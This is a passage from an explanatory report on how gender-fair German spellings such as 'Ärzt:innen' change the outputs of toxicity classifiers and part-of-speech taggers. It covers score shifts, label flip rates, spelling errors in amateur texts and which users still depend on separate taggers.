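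The changes partly cancelled out. The classifiers' F1 score, averaged over the possible labels, fell by up to 1 point or rose by up to 4, depending on the task and the form. Forms that name both genders or use a special character raised the score in 17 of 20 comparisons. Neutral wording and De-e, which change more of the sentence, raised it in only five of ten. The models' ranking hardly changed, so a developer who only wants to choose the best classifier can still use the old tests, but this doesn't help people whose comments get the wrong label.

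The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether people who use gender-fair language are worse off. They would be if comments with "Ärzt:innen" changed from "not toxic" to "toxic" more often than the reverse. If both changes were equally common, the main problem would be that the classifier is inconsistent.

It would also help to know how many labels change after a small edit unrelated to gender. Brandl and colleagues found that replacing full stops with exclamation marks had about as much effect as using neutral pronouns. Waldis and colleagues found that labels changed more often when the model's predictions on the original text had been less certain, as one would expect from almost any edit. However, the results differed between the star, the colon and the underscore, so the exact spelling seems to matter.

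Real texts may cause more trouble than the test suggests, because the published dataset contains corrected forms, while internet users write without a proofreader. The proofreader had to correct 16.9% of the versions that eight amateurs had written, and 31% of their social media texts with the star. A typical mistake was "Studenten\*innen" instead of "Student\*innen" ("students").

### Who still depends on separate taggers

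Large language models have made tagger errors less important for many users. Someone who asks a model to summarise a text or classify a complaint doesn't need a separate tagger, so a wrong tag for "hen" can't mislead a later program. But the model can still misread the word. In the German tests, models given only instructions changed their labels more often than smaller models trained on each task. The instructed models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

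Separate tags still matter to linguists who search large text collections by part of speech or dictionary form. If a tagger gives inclusive spellings the wrong dictionary form, a study of how gender-fair language spreads could underestimate its use. Kupietz's correction tool addresses this problem for German. Tags also matter in specialised tools that include a parser, such as Bing's program for rewriting translations in another gender.

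Researchers who measure gender bias also depend on taggers. In tests such as those by Manna and colleagues, a tagger's mistakes can make a translation system look worse at handling gender than it is.
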